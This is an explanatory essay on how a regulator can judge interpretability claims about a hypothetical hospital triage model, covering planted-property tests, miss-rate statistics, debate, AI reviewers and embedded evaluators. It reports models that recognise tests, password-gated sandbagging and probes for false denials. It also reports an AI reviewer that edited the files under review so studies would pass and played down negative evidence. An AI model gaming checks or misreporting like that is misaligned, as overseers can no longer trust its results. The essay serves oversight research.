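Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record. They were among the tools that helped with race bias in Wang and colleagues' medical models. But Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results because they gave so little valid signal, and in *AuditBench* they helped little on any type of model. One exception was an *AuditBench* model that was hostile to AI regulation, where a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the prompting tools raised them to 15.

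In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested a sparse autoencoder on artificial data they had built from components they chose, so they knew what it should find. It recovered 9% of the components. Real activations may be easier or harder to break into components than this artificial data.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar view by March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders sometimes did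 better than simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to those methods did not consistently improve results.

Sceptics sometimes read too much into Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) open *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, although they later make clear that the decision was about sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's interpretability team kept studying models' internals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda describes the team's shift from trying to understand models completely to work that researchers can test on practical tasks.

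The most useful lesson for an overseer from these comparisons is to ask how the simplest alternative performed. If the triage developer reports that its sparse autoencoder identified 15 of 20 planted models, the regulator should ask how many a plain probe identified, and how many someone could have identified by comparing the scores of insured and uninsured patients.

### What a clean result is worth

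Suppose the triage developer runs the test with 40 models, and its method correctly flags all 20 that use insurance status. It would be tempting to conclude that the method never misses, but a method with a modest miss rate could also get through 20 models without a mistake. If m is the true miss rate and the results are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − m)^20. The highest miss rate that the data plausibly allow is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

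m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

This is the 95% upper bound, about 13.9%. The regulator can use it as a cautious estimate of the miss rate.

She also needs to estimate, without relying on the analysis, how likely the triage model is to use insurance status. Suppose she puts this at 30%, because hospital records contain many clues to insurance and some past decisions probably depended on it. Suppose the method also wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean models, a false-positive rate of 10%. Imagine 1,000 models like the hospital's. About 300 use insurance status, and the method would clear 13.9% of them, or about 42. The other 700 don't use it, and the method would clear 90% of them, or 630. Of the 672 models cleared, 42, or about 6%, use insurance status.

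The clean result therefore lowers the probability from 30% to about 6%. Whether this is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Testing more planted models would make a clean result more convincing.

| Result on models that use insurance status | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Probability of use after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed out of 20 | 21.6% | 9% |
| None missed out of 20 | 13.9% | 6% |
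| 3 missed out of 300 | 2.6% | 1% |
| None missed out of 300 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

When a method misses none, the regulator can get almost the same bound in her head by dividing 3 by the number of models. For 300 models, the bound is about 1%.

The false-positive rate matters much less for a clean result. If it were 30% instead of 10%, the probability after a clean result on the 20-model test would be about 8% instead of 6%. The starting estimate matters more. If the regulator had started at 60%, perhaps because uninsured patients were getting suspiciously low scores, the probability after a clean result would be about 19%. She should make this estimate before she sees the developer's analysis, and check how much the answer changes if the estimate is wrong.

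The calculation also assumes that the planted models resemble the hospital's model and differ enough from one another to count as separate tests. If staff made all 300 from one starting model and one set of altered records, the models might all store insurance status in the same place, and a method that found it in one would find it in all. The evidence would then be closer to a single success than to 300. The regulator could ask for 300 models made from, say, 15 combinations of starting model, training method and data, with separate results for each combination.

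### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a property by giving an existing model extra training on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that this leaves obvious traces. The researchers ran ordinary web text through a model before and after such training and compared the activations on the first few words. The differences pointed to the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. When a model had learned a preference for cats, the words they extracted from the differences included "cat" and "kitty". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. A bias that a triage model picked up from millions of ordinary records might not leave such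 traces.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects the success of internal tools. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, often produced the models that were hardest to read with the tools.

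Quirks were even harder to identify in models that had learned them from another model's answers. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in those that had learned it from another model. A developer could therefore get a low miss rate, perhaps unintentionally, by planting the property in a way that makes it easy to detect.

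The most direct evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd responses by ordinary models, then edited the prompts to find the cause. One model misread a short piece of computer code because two variables were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "a" and "b".

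They then asked an AI predictor whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder (the kind of tool Anthropic used for its September system card). None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all had helped in earlier games with models that had planted quirks. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools rarely showed which part of the prompt mattered. The predictors could not alter the models' activations, however, so the result doesn't apply to interventions.

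One reply from defenders of planted models is that a test that is too easy can still expose a bad method. If the triage developer's analysis misses 8 of 20 models in which staff crudely planted the use of insurance status, it is unlikely to do better on a model that picked it up by accident. The regulator can treat the measured miss rate as a best case and reject methods that do badly even on this easy test.

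Another reply is that planted models can also be too hard to read. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted models and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding. A model may have learned only to recite a denial, in which case a lie detector that finds no lie is right. Wang and colleagues found that crude training can damage a model's general abilities, and that in some sets one internal tool worked better on the less damaged models. But among their medical models, those with better general abilities showed clearer signs of the race bias and fainter signs of the gender bias.

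Researchers can also make the planting more realistic. Wang and colleagues recommend using training methods that change the original model less, and checking that the planted model still answers ordinary questions normally. The triage developer could also let the bias arise from the training data. It could train some models on records from hospitals where uninsured patients had waited longer, and others on records that staff had corrected for this. Paired records would then show which models had learned to use insurance status. This would take more work than adding a bias directly, but the models would have acquired the bias much as the hospital's model might have.

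### Why absence is the hardest claim to support

When an internal method finds something, researchers can usually check the finding in another way. In *AuditBench*, the sparse autoencoder's hint about regulation led the investigator to ask the model about AI laws until it showed its bias. If the triage developer's method flags a component as responding to insurance, staff can alter the component and see whether the score changes. A clean result gives researchers nothing to follow up, and it looks the same whether the property is absent, the tool can't detect it, or they looked at the wrong moment.

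Hollinsworth and colleagues produced a clear example of the last problem. They trained a model to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free plan. When the instructions said the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. When the instructions said the user was on the free plan, it caught only 2% of the false denials, no more than the share of honest answers it wrongly flagged.

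The probe may not have been at fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, which might be said to believe it has no hidden goal. An auditor who had tested the model only as a free user would have accurately reported no sign of deception in that setting, but the report would have been wrong about the model as a whole. A triage model could similarly use insurance status only when the emergency department is full. If all the test records came from quiet nights, even a method that never misses an active mechanism would not detect this use of insurance status.

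Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a related objection. Any explanation of a large model that is short enough for a person to understand has to leave out rare cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. The omitted cases are the ones that matter for an absence claim. A developer may correctly describe how its model scores 99% of patients without having examined the remaining 1%, for whom insurance could affect the score.

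The claim that a model has no hidden aim of any kind is even harder to test. When the claim is that a model does not use insurance status, researchers can plant that behaviour in a model and measure how often they miss it. They cannot plant an aim that nobody has thought of. A method that finds all 14 *AuditBench* behaviours might still miss a fifteenth, and researchers cannot calculate how likely that is from the results on the 14.

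Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly add some evidence to an audit that also uses other methods. They think current methods are far from the more ambitious aim of establishing, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. Even if detectors achieved this, a model could still have a goal it was not aware of. The later probes in *Telling FIBS* are more accurate, but Hollinsworth and colleagues say researchers would need to understand personas better before using these probes for ambitious audits of new models.

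### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This can also affect internal methods, even though they don't depend on the model's answers, because the activations that researchers analyse usually come from test inputs too. If a model ignores insurance status whenever a record looks artificial, its activations on artificial records may show no use of insurance status either.

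Researchers can try to detect inside the model whether it has recognised a test, as Anthropic has done, but such a method is hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers most want internal tools for questions that nothing else can settle, including whether a model silently recognised a test. Without known answers to compare against, nobody can say how often the tools are right. Researchers can also use steering to make a model treat a test as real. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. But if steering doesn't change the model's behaviour, either the recognition made no difference or the steering failed to remove it.

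A known-answer test can include models that behave differently under examination than elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, for example, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The triage developer could likewise train some models to use insurance status only on realistic records, with misspellings, missing entries and abbreviations. If the developer's method misses these models when staff use tidy test records, a clean result on such records is little evidence of how the hospital's model treats patients.

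A small model trained only to turn patient records into scores is unlikely to have learned what a test is, but a large language model that reads the notes might well notice two records that differ in a single word. The regulator can make the model less likely to recognize a test by asking for real records with names removed, and by having the hospital mix the altered ones into an ordinary night's patients so that the two versions of a record never arrive together.

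## Getting help from opposing experts, independent reruns and AI reviewers

The developer's staff tell the triage regulator that the model does not use insurance status, and the patients' group's researchers tell her it does. Both sides have probes, controls and p-values, and she cannot repeat either analysis. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Much of the modern discussion starts from Goldman (2001), who asked in *Experts* how people who remain novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another.

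The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. For example, someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed might believe a stranger who describes the passing traffic, but would stop believing the stranger after looking up and seeing a blindfold on them, even without knowing anything about cars.

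### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

He divided the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only specialists can check, such as "Component 4,812 carries the effect of insurance," and exoteric ones, which outsiders can check too, such as "All the insured patients came from one hospital." Most of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, and a novice also has trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

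A debate can still give her indirect evidence. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can produce them. The regulator could make smooth delivery matter less by collecting objections and replies in writing. If the patients' researchers ask whether the developer tested any records from crowded nights, and the developer replies at length about something else, she can see that the developer hasn't answered the question.

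How much weight agreement among experts deserves depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a novice who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs. Goldman holds that when opinions depend entirely on one another, a novice should not be swayed by more than one of them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general.

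Most laboratories fall somewhere between following another laboratory's conclusions and judging them independently. Suppose the regulator thinks a finding has a 50% chance of being right, and a second laboratory then endorses it. If that laboratory endorses everything the first one publishes, the chance stays at 50%. If it would endorse 95% of correct findings and 60% of wrong ones, the chance rises to 95/(95 + 60), or about 61%. If it would endorse 95% of correct findings but only 10% of wrong ones, the chance rises to about 90%. She should therefore ask what the second laboratory did before agreeing, and whether it has ever disagreed.

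Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifiers award them to people who have mastered methods the certifiers approve. The FBI's hair examiners had credentials of this kind. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI auditing lacks even a standard for what a rigorous audit involves. A licence for evaluators could fill the gap, but the regulator would learn little about their accuracy unless applicants had to pass tests with known answers. A licensing body run by established evaluators might also exclude newcomers with better methods.

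Knowing what each side wants rarely settles a dispute like this one, because an expert with a stake in the outcome may still be right. The developer wants approval and the patients' group wants to prove discrimination, so each has a motive to try many probes and report the one that best supports its case. The regulator can use these motives to decide what to ask each side.

Track records are more useful, because some claims that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Known-answer tests let non-specialists check mechanistic claims in a similar way. If the regulator gives both teams the same test with 40 models, and one team gets 37 right and the other 24, she has a reason to prefer the first team's methods, at least for models like those in the test, even if she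 doesn't understand how the methods work.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It accepts that a novice can hardly settle the experts' question for herself, and it also questions whether novices can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgement. That is a good reason to bring in people who can criticise or repeat the work, instead of asking the regulator to study the experts harder.

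### When a critic points out the flaw

The Supreme Court's *Daubert* opinion named vigorous cross-examination and presenting contrary evidence among the proper ways to attack weak but admissible evidence, and psychologists have tested both.

Austin and Kovera (2015) found that cross-examination by a scientifically informed lawyer helped mock jurors recognise a missing control group, but not poor measurement. In experiments by Levett and Kovera, an opposing expert made jurors doubt the experts on both sides, whether or not the first expert's study was sound, without making them better at judging evidence. Jones and Kovera (2015) got a better result when the opposing expert used a visual aid to explain the criticism. The triage regulator could, for example, ask for a small table of how many insured and uninsured records came from each hospital, which would make the confound much easier to see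 than a paragraph about sampling.

Salerno and colleagues studied both criticism and group discussion. Their 192 students formed 32 juries of six and heard a case, much like Robert Joiner's, in which a man blamed his colon cancer on PCBs at work. One expert presented a sound study of rats. The other's study had no control group, exposed the rats in an unrealistic way, and had not been peer reviewed. In every trial, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for each side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weak study.

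Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after they discussed the case.

| What the lawyers raised | When jurors gave the rating | Expert with the strong study | Expert with the weak study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | Before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | After discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| The weak study's flaws as well | Before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 |
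| The weak study's flaws as well | After discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Without the criticism, jurors at first found the expert with the weak study slightly more credible. With it, they rated the two about equally before discussion and about a point and a half apart afterwards. Unlike Levett and Kovera's jurors, they did not become more sceptical of both experts.

The effect of discussion on verdicts is less clear. Salerno and colleagues scored each juror on a 22-point scale, from complete confidence in the wrong verdict to complete confidence in the right one, which was the verdict the stronger study supported. The average rose by about 1.2 points during discussion, whether or not jurors had heard about the flaws. But the researchers' statistical model, which also accounted for how much each juror enjoys effortful thinking, showed a reliable benefit across jurors only when they had heard about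 the flaws. Among jurors who hadn't, those who dislike effortful thinking seemed to do worse after discussion, though this could have been chance.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict within half an hour. The others chose the wrong one or failed to agree. Juries that made more comments were, if anything, less likely to get it right. A hospital board should therefore receive the criticism before it meets.

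The lawyers in this experiment read questions written by psychologists who knew which study was flawed and why. Kovera's surveys showed that real lawyers seldom identify such flaws. A critic helps the regulator only if they can find the problem, and few people can do that for an interpretability study.

### Debates between AI models

Some researchers hope that AI models can supply the criticism. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about stories that the models had read but the human judges had not. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

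A year earlier, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared hearing a debate with hearing a single adviser, using people instead of AI models to argue. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. A regulator who reads only the developer's report is in much the same position as the judges who heard only one adviser.

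Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of questions, with weaker AI models as the judges. The judges again did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But debate was clearly better than no advice only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic.

The triage regulator also lacks information that the debaters would have, so there is reason to expect debate to help her. But Khan and colleagues' judges could understand the debaters' quotations, and they knew which ones to trust because a program checked them against the story and marked the genuine ones. If one AI debater tells the regulator that patching a component closed 75% of the gap between insured and uninsured patients, and the other says 5%, she has no text to check either figure against, so someone has to run the patch again.

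### Running the analysis again

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer called MechEvalAgent. It receives the code and data behind an interpretability study as well as the written report. It compares the report with the code, runs the code, and repeats the experiment without access to the report. A separate AI agent then compares the new results with the originals. The system also tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new examples.

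The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of interpretability research. People wrote ten of them, and an AI research agent produced the other 20. Half of the agent's pieces repeated published studies, and the rest pursued open questions, such as which circuit detects sarcasm. For each piece, a human expert and MechEvalAgent answered the same checklist of yes-or-no questions, and they agreed more than 80% of the time. The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more.

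Some of the failures undermined the report's conclusion. One AI-written report on the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the recipient's name stated that the results strongly supported the proposed mechanism, but the circuit alone had kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name in the test, so it did not reproduce the behaviour. Another report identified a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but disabling that circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as disabling random components. The human expert had written only that the justification was insufficient.

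Other failures could not be detected from the report alone. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used all the examples and got a better result, 0.72. In a human-written project, the code for two of the paper's experiments was missing.

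Reading a report, even carefully, cannot replace rerunning the analysis. Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the reviewer, one that could read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, no better than tossing a coin for each answer. Part of this drop was inevitable, since nobody can tell from a document whether a program will run. But the restricted reviewers also failed too many items, much like the judges who excluded most expert evidence, whether the study behind it was sound or flawed.

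The study leaves unclear how far an overseer can trust such a reviewer. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each piece, so the study cannot show how often two independent experts would have agreed. The research also contained no deliberately planted errors to test the reviewer against, so the 80% figure measures agreement with people who can make mistakes. The firearms test had a similar problem, because it accepted "inconclusive" on the grounds that some examiners had chosen it.

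The 51 extra failures are also hard to interpret. The experts rated the reviewer's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of its objections were reasonable. But the researchers ran the reviewer three times and counted an item as a failure if it failed in any run. If a single run wrongly failed 5% of sound items and the runs were independent, this rule would wrongly fail about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Failures also vary in importance. More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, but many of these problems were missing software packages or similar faults that a programmer could fix without changing the result. The regulator should ask which failures would change the conclusion.

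The AI reviewer needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that a study would pass, although it had been told not to. It also played down negative evidence when its instructions were unclear. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change, which largely stopped the editing. A regulator who uses such a tool should give it a read-only copy of the files and keep a log of what it runs.

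Human reviewers still found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one case, a report gave a neuron's effect as an average over several tasks when the figure came from only one. The human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated research and about an hour for human-written research, so an overseer could reasonably use both MechEvalAgent and human reviewers.

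A rerun on the same records can miss flaws in how they were collected. If the insured and uninsured records came from different hospitals, for example, the rerun will reproduce the same misleading result. The regulator can reduce this risk by having someone run the developer's code on records she chooses, such as a month of admissions from a hospital that took no part in the original study.

### Outsiders inside the company

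To rerun an analysis, an outsider needs the model's weights, the code and the data, which most companies keep secret. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of American law.

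Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially.

Supporters argue that outsiders who see only the finished model are brought in too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and that safety also depends on procedures outsiders cannot see. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks, has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the proposal. But the paper's argument also applies to the triage model, because an outsider who receives only the final analysis cannot tell how many probes staff tried before it.

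Critics worry that evaluators who work alongside the people they assess will grow too close to them. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects the evaluators to befriend staff over Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents would help them no more than none. In the triage case, those people would include whoever chose the patient records and whoever labelled the components.

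Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which found that AI models behave slightly differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. Their answers tended to be more cautious with users who seemed to work at an AI company. An evaluator who tests a model through a company account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

METR's first reports under close access give some evidence on both sides, although they concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not what happens inside its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees, and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

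The evaluators were willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access also revealed a difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public version, released in August, put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Only someone who had read both versions could have told the public that the public one sounded more certain.

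The redactions to the November assessment support the critics of Amodei's proposal, which let the company withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo objected to any right to withhold information, and Edwards predicted that redaction decisions would be political and commercial. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

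METR had secured the right to say when redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, as novices have to trust an expert. A regulator with legal powers can instead read the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality and publish a conclusion. Bank supervisors can do this because they work for a public authority, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by invitation.

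People who sue have to ask a court to order disclosure, because they have neither an invitation nor a regulator's powers. The results vary. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court upheld a prison sentence even though the judge had seen a computerised risk score whose developer kept the formula secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered the maker of a DNA analysis program to let defence experts examine its source code under a confidentiality order. A patient who sued over the triage model would need more than source code, because her experts would have to run the model with its weights and alter its activations.

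### A neutral expert

A judge who doubts both sides' experts can appoint her own. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the appointed expert must report any findings to both parties and can be cross-examined by either. In the American lawsuits over silicone breast implants, a federal judge appointed four scientists in 1996 to review the research. They reported in 1998 that the research did not show that implants cause diseases of the immune system or connective tissue.

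The triage regulator could similarly choose an outside researcher, have the developer pay through a fee the regulator controls, and require full access to the model. Neither side would have picked this researcher, so interests and biases would be less of a worry than with the developer's staff or the patients' researchers. An embedded evaluator has more time to learn how a company works, but the company chooses whom to admit and may limit what the evaluator can publish.

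Neutral experts can also be wrong, and a regulator who cannot assess their work may just accept their conclusions. The developer and the patients' group should therefore be free to criticise the neutral expert's report in writing, and the expert's method needs a measured error rate, just as their methods do. The regulator should first give the expert the model and the records, and share either side's findings only after the expert has written down an answer, as in a blind check of forensic evidence.

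## What to demand and how to decide

An overseer can learn most of what she needs to know about a mechanistic claim by asking the developer to answer seven questions in writing. The table lists the questions, with invented sample answers for the triage model.

| Question | Sufficient answer | Evasive answer | Can she judge it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly do you say happens inside the model? | "Version 3.2 does not use ability to pay, whether recorded or inferred, to set the score." | "Our analysis is consistent with fair scoring." | Yes |
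| What result would have made you withdraw the claim? | "A change of more than half a point when we altered the insurance pattern. We wrote this down beforehand." | "Nothing we saw gave cause for concern." | Mostly, but a statistician should check the limit |
| What did the same analysis find where there was nothing to find? | Results for randomised copies and random patterns, next to the real ones | "We used a well-established method." | She can see whether a comparison exists, but needs help to judge whether it was the right one |
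| How often does the method miss? | "In a blind test, it caught 19 of the 20 models that used insurance and couldn't tell for the other one." | "Our probe is 97% accurate." | She can read the counts, but needs help to judge how staff planted the property |
| How closely do your test models and records resemble ours? | A list of the differences in size, training and patients, with results for each group | "We tested on a wide range of data." | Yes for the records, no for the models |
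| Who has repeated the analysis, and what did they know beforehand? | "An outside laboratory with full access, which wrote down its answer before seeing ours." | "A second team reviewed the work and agreed." | Yes, though someone else has to do the rerun |
| What else did you try, and what failed? | A dated log of every probe, layer and set of records, including those that staff dropped | "We report the most informative results." | She can count the attempts, but needs help to check the log against the files |

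From the answer to the opening question, the regulator learns whether the developer is claiming that information is readable, used, sufficient, completely accounted for, or absent. Cautious wording doesn't change the kind of claim. In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues classified "may encode" as the same kind of claim as "encodes", though with less confidence in the classification. If the developer can't say what it is claiming, or what would have refuted it, nobody can test the claim, and the regulator doesn't need the other five answers.

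Lee (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The regulator can check predictions herself. She could choose 100 records, tell the developer how she will edit them, and ask it to predict which scores will change, using its account of the model's internals. Someone who has seen only the records should make predictions too. If that person's predictions are just as accurate, the developer's account has added nothing.

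### A longer list for trained auditors

Lan and colleagues list ten general pitfalls in interpretability studies, with a check for each.

| Pitfall | What auditors should check |
|---|---|
| A plausible explanation fails on broader data | Whether it holds for altered inputs and for data that researchers set aside |
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Results on random or complete data, including negative cases |
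| Nobody ran basic sanity checks | Whether the finding disappears in random models |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Results of interventions |
| Several explanations fit the evidence | Tests of rival explanations, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Researchers rely on automatic labels | Interventions on the labelled components, and labels from random models |
| A sparse autoencoder finds different components each time researchers train it | Whether the same components recur over several training runs |
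| Backup pathways hide a component's effect | Results of disabling several parts in different combinations |
| Researchers tell a human story about the model | Whether they can describe the same finding as causes and operations |
| The result depends on the wording of the input or the choice of data | Results for several wordings, data sets and random starting points |

Researchers should also run checks specific to the tools they use. For example, they should repeat activation patching with several kinds of altered input and try steering on varied tasks.

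To show how an audit might go, Lan and colleagues invent a study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The study used activation patching and concluded that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and data, and read a sample of the descriptions. They confirm that the altered descriptions are realistic and change the model's answer. Then they retrace the search for the important components, record the model's results before and after patching, and repeat the main experiments on new descriptions. They find no problems in these steps.

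Then they find that the study measured success using only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several of the components make almost no difference or have an effect in the wrong direction. For example, suppose the model can answer "urgent", "non-urgent" or something else, and gives each a raw score of 2, so each has a probability of one third. A patch lowers the third score to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of "urgent" rises to 47%, but so does the probability of "non-urgent", and the model still doesn't favour either label.

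The auditors conclude that hospitals can't use the study yet. Repeating the experiments did not expose the flaw that invalidated the study, because the repeat used the same measurement. An emergency physician could have judged whether the altered symptoms made medical sense, but she would have needed help to find the flaw.

Lan and colleagues also sketch a way to grade claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it contains no unnecessary parts. Software would combine evidence, such as how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection, into a score between 0 and 1. Cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 would turn the score into a grade from A to E, which people would then verify.

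They also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check which of ten kinds of evidence a written explanation contains. It found eight in a sample explanation of the circuit that completes sentences with the recipient's name. The missing two were evidence that the result held from different random starting points, and that it held when researchers chose differently between parts that seemed equally dispensable.

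Neither the grades nor the tool would help much with the triage claim. A circuit can be minimal and still miss a second route from insurance status to the score, so an A for minimality is not evidence that no such route exists. The tool checks only whether a report contains evidence, and Bai and colleagues found that AI reviewers that could not run the code were poor judges of a study. Lan and colleagues present all this as a starting point for discussion and say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

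### How medicine grades evidence

Medicine already has a grading system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* reports that more than 120 organisations have endorsed it or use it. Reviewers rate their certainty that a treatment's true effect lies in a particular range, or on one side of a threshold, as high, moderate, low or very low.

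*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that randomised trials start at high certainty, while observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, indirect evidence or signs of unpublished studies. They can raise it if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

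An overseer could treat internal evidence similarly, although nobody seems to have tested this. Evidence from interventions would start with a higher rating than evidence from probes. A missing randomised control would count as a risk of bias, a test on only 20 planted models as imprecision, and contradictory accounts from two laboratories as inconsistency. Evidence from models much smaller than the hospital's would count as indirect. Guyatt and colleagues are suspicious when all the evidence comes from small studies that industry paid for, and a regulator should be equally suspicious when it all comes from the developer. A claim that the model uses insurance status would get a higher rating if a stronger "uninsured" pattern lowered the urgency score further, because that would resemble an effect that grows with the dose.

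GRADE also separates rating the evidence from making the decision. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), reviewers generally make a strong recommendation only when certainty is high or moderate, and almost always make a conditional one when it is low. They also consider what patients value, and may consider costs, feasibility and equity. The triage regulator could likewise write down how certain she is about the claim before deciding what to do about the model.

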